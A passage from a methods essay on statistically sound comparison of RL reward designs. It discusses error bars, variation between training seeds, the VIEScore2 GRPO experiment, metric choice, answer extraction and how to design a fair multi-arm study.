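| As in the second row, but with 16 answers per question | 1,200 |

The last row accounts for two sources of noise, the model's random sampling and the choice of questions. Averaging several answers to each question reduces only the sampling noise. According to Wang, on MATH-500 the standard error from sampling is usually at least twice the standard error from the choice of questions, and the table assumes that ratio. Several of the comparisons described earlier used 100 to 660 test questions, too few to detect a two-point gain reliably with one answer per question.

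Published error bars can also be too narrow. Several questions about one image aren't independent, because a model that misreads the image may get all of them wrong. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, accounting for this dependence raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If a standard error is half its proper size, a gap that looks two standard errors wide is really one.

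### Variation between training runs

Two training runs with the same reward don't produce the same model, because they sample different answers and may use the questions in a different order. A larger test doesn't reduce this variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) measured it by repeating one training recipe and changing only the random seed, the number that starts the random choices. The variation between runs was roughly twice as large as the error bar researchers usually quote.

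Cabral and colleagues trained once with each reward, using the same seed, and say that this isolates the effect of the reward, but sharing a seed doesn't remove chance from the comparison. Once two rewards lead to different updates, the models begin to sample different answers, and the runs diverge much as they would with different seeds.

*MLToolBench* (2026), which trains agents for machine-learning development, reports three runs with the same reward, based only on the outcome. They succeeded on 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8% of familiar tasks, a standard deviation of 1.0 point. With that much variation between runs, two agents trained with equally good rewards will differ by at least a point about half the time. Among five such agents, the best will lead the worst by 2.3 points on average. One run per reward is therefore too few to rank rewards whose true effects are within a point or two of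 each other.

With three runs per reward and the same standard deviation, the difference between the averages has to be about 2.3 points to be significant at the 5% level. With five runs, 1.5 points are enough. The method that *MLToolBench* proposes improves by more than this, averaging 68.7% against 47.9% on familiar tasks and 48.0% against 43.0% on unfamiliar ones. The paper also tests the final model from every run instead of choosing a seed or checkpoint by its test score.

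*QLPO* (2026), which presents a method for making answers shorter, describes its accuracy differences as small relative to the variation between seeds. Over three runs each, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 69.0% with the method and 68.7% with ordinary GRPO, with standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.5. The effect on length was much clearer, with answers becoming 27% shorter.

### VIEScore2, a GRPO run repeated three times

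In *VIEScore2*, Du, Ku and colleagues (2026) compared repeated GRPO runs with additional supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They trained Qwen3-VL-8B to judge AI-generated images by giving quality scores and listing the defective cells of a 16 × 16 grid. After four epochs of SFT, each a full pass through about 38,000 examples, they ran GRPO three times, each with a different seed and a different sample of 2,400 examples. Most of the reward was graded by how well the listed cells overlapped with the true ones, with smaller parts for accurate scores and a valid format. As a control, they gave the SFT model a fifth epoch of SFT.

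The table shows the average overlap per image, measured as intersection over union (IoU), and the F1 score. F1, calculated over all images together, combines the share of listed cells that are defective with the share of defective cells that the model lists.

| Training | IoU | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, four epochs | 0.296 | 0.471 |
| SFT, five epochs | 0.297 | 0.472 |
| GRPO, first run | 0.324 | 0.506 |
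| GRPO, second run | 0.320 | 0.483 |
| GRPO, third run | 0.325 | 0.493 |

All three GRPO runs beat the fifth epoch on both measures. In IoU, they lead it by at least 0.023 and differ from one another by at most 0.005, which is good evidence that GRPO improved this model.

The fifth epoch of SFT is a weak control. The learning rate had fallen to about a tenth of its peak when that epoch began and reached zero by the end, so the extra SFT could hardly change the model. SFT also trained only a small set of added parameters, while GRPO updated the whole model. A fresh round of SFT with its own learning-rate schedule would have been a stricter test.

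Du and colleagues also removed parts of the reward, with one run for each version. F1 was 0.481 with the overlap part alone, 0.496 with the format part added, and 0.506 with the score part added as well. They attribute a small gain in F1 to the score part. But F1 with the full reward ranged from 0.483 to 0.506 across seeds, almost the same spread, so these runs can't show that either the format part or the score part helped.

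### When the metric decides the winner

Even a gain that holds up over many questions and runs may appear in only one measure. Jia and colleagues gave vision-language models simple tools for counting. A model could place a numbered tag on each object and look at the marked image, zoom in, gray out objects it had counted or add a coordinate grid. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-32B, again without any training, on the 272 images of dots:

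| Method | Exact accuracy | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Answering at once | 60.7% | 1.6 |
| Reasoning step by step | 53.7% | 2.7 |
| Listing coordinates | 66.5% | 6.6 |
| Tags | 68.0% | 17.5 |
| Tags and zoom | 65.1% | 49.4 |
| All tools | 64.3% | 12.5 |

Tags gave the highest exact accuracy but made the mean absolute error (MAE) about eleven times as large as answering immediately did. Jia and colleagues attribute the larger error to the model occasionally producing a runaway series of coordinates. Sixteen answers that were each 270 too high would account for the whole increase and lower exact accuracy by at most six points. Tags are therefore the better choice for someone who needs exact counts, but not for someone who adds up the counts from many images.

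The mix of images can reverse the result too. On a harder subset of 50 dot images, tags lowered the same model's exact accuracy from 48% to 36%. The paired 95% confidence interval for that change runs from −26 to +2 points, so the drop could be due to chance.

A measure can also leave out the cases that got worse. The IoU in the *VIEScore2* experiment covers only images with defects. Of 115 clean images from one of the data sources, 63 had a false alarm before GRPO and 85 had one afterwards.

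### Testing with the training formula

A model trained on one formula has a built-in advantage when the test uses the same formula. For example, on the foggy photographs of 10, 12 or 20 sheep, a model trained with exact match learns to answer 10, while one trained with mean relative accuracy (MRA) learns to answer 11.

| Reward used in training | Answer | MRA | Exact accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 10 | 57.5% | 40% |
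| MRA | 11 | 58.0% | 0% |

If the test reports only MRA, the model trained with the graded reward scores half a point higher even though it never gives the right count. If the test reports only exact accuracy, the exact-match reward has the same kind of advantage. Both results are correct, but each mainly confirms that the model learned what it was rewarded for.

GRPO also has this advantage in the *VIEScore2* comparison. When all cells have equal weight, an image with defects and an overlap reward of $D$ has an IoU of exactly $D/(2-D)$. GRPO therefore trained the model on nearly the same quantity that the test measures, while SFT trained it to reproduce text. The improvement still matters to anyone who wants better overlap. To test whether one reward produces a generally better model, researchers need at least one measure that none of the compared models was trained on.

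### Extracting and sampling the answers

In June 2026, a training run in a small GSM8K experiment appeared to succeed under one test and fail under another. The experimenter trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 100 problems with three exact-match rewards. One accepted the correct number anywhere in the reply, another checked only the last number, and the third checked only a number inside answer tags.

For the model trained with the last-number rule, accuracy rose from 26.5% before training to 32.5% after when the test sampled answers at random and applied the same rule. But it fell from 46% to 32% when the model always chose its most probable next token and another language model identified the final answer. The two tests differ in both decoding and extraction, but decoding probably explains most of the difference in starting accuracy, since the untrained model scored about 44% without random sampling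 even under the last-number rule.

The model trained with the tag rule shows the effect of extraction more clearly. Its accuracy rose from 10% to 27% when the test accepted only answers inside the tags, but from 26.5% to 28.2% when the test used the last number. The share of replies with proper tags more than doubled, so most of the 17-point gain came from formatting.

Each reward had only one training run, and the test without random sampling had 50 problems. The fall from 46% to 32% is a difference of seven problems, or about one and a half standard errors if the scores are treated as independent. The experiment therefore can't show which reward trains a model best, but it does give a reason to choose the extraction rule and decoding settings before comparing rewards, and to keep them the same throughout.

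### A fair comparison

None of the experiments on numerical answers described so far trains a model with all four kinds of reward and several seeds for each. A fair comparison would start every run from the same model and use the same training questions, number of sampled answers and number of steps. It would have five arms:

- an exact-match reward
- a tolerance reward
- a graded reward
- a composite reward
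- a format reward alone, because learning the format can raise accuracy by itself

The first four arms would include the same format reward with the same weight. Otherwise the comparison would also change how much formatting matters.

Tolerance, graded and composite rewards have settings that exact match lacks, such as a margin, a width or the size of the bonus. In Xi and colleagues' room-measurement study, changing only the number of steps in a stepped reward moved the score by up to 2.7 points. Researchers therefore have to choose these settings on separate validation questions. If they try ten widths and report the one with the best test score, they give the graded reward ten chances at a lucky result. Researchers should also put equal effort into tuning the learning rate for each reward, since a reward can look poor only because its updates are too large or too small.

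Running five seeds in each of the five arms takes 25 training runs. A small model makes sense here because one run of a large model can't replace repeated runs. The researchers should test the final checkpoint of every run, or choose checkpoints by a rule they fixed in advance, and report each run's result along with the average.

Researchers can also check the test itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* compares two samples from the same model, so any difference between them is due to chance. Similarly, researchers can train two sets of exact-match runs that differ only in their seeds. If the test often shows a significant difference between the sets, its error bars are too narrow.

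A gap that isn't significant doesn't prove that two rewards work equally well. To show that, researchers should decide beforehand what gap would be negligible, then check whether the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within that limit. With a standard deviation of 1 point between runs and a limit of 1 point, this takes at least nine runs per reward, and more if the two averages differ.

Sampling 16 answers to each test question provides most of the necessary measures. Averaging the scores of these samples gives more precise estimates of exact accuracy and MAE than a single answer would, and the samples also give pass@k for any $k$ up to 16. Comparing pass@1 with pass@16 helps show whether a reward made the model more reliable or narrowed its answers. Scoring the median of the samples shows how much of a reduction in MAE is available without further training. The researchers should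 also test the most probable answer separately, since the GSM8K experiment suggests that its score can move in the opposite direction from the sampled average.

Results for small and large numbers belong in separate rows, because a few crowded images can dominate an average. Publishing each model's answer to every question, along with the reference answer, would let others make paired comparisons and apply measures the study left out.
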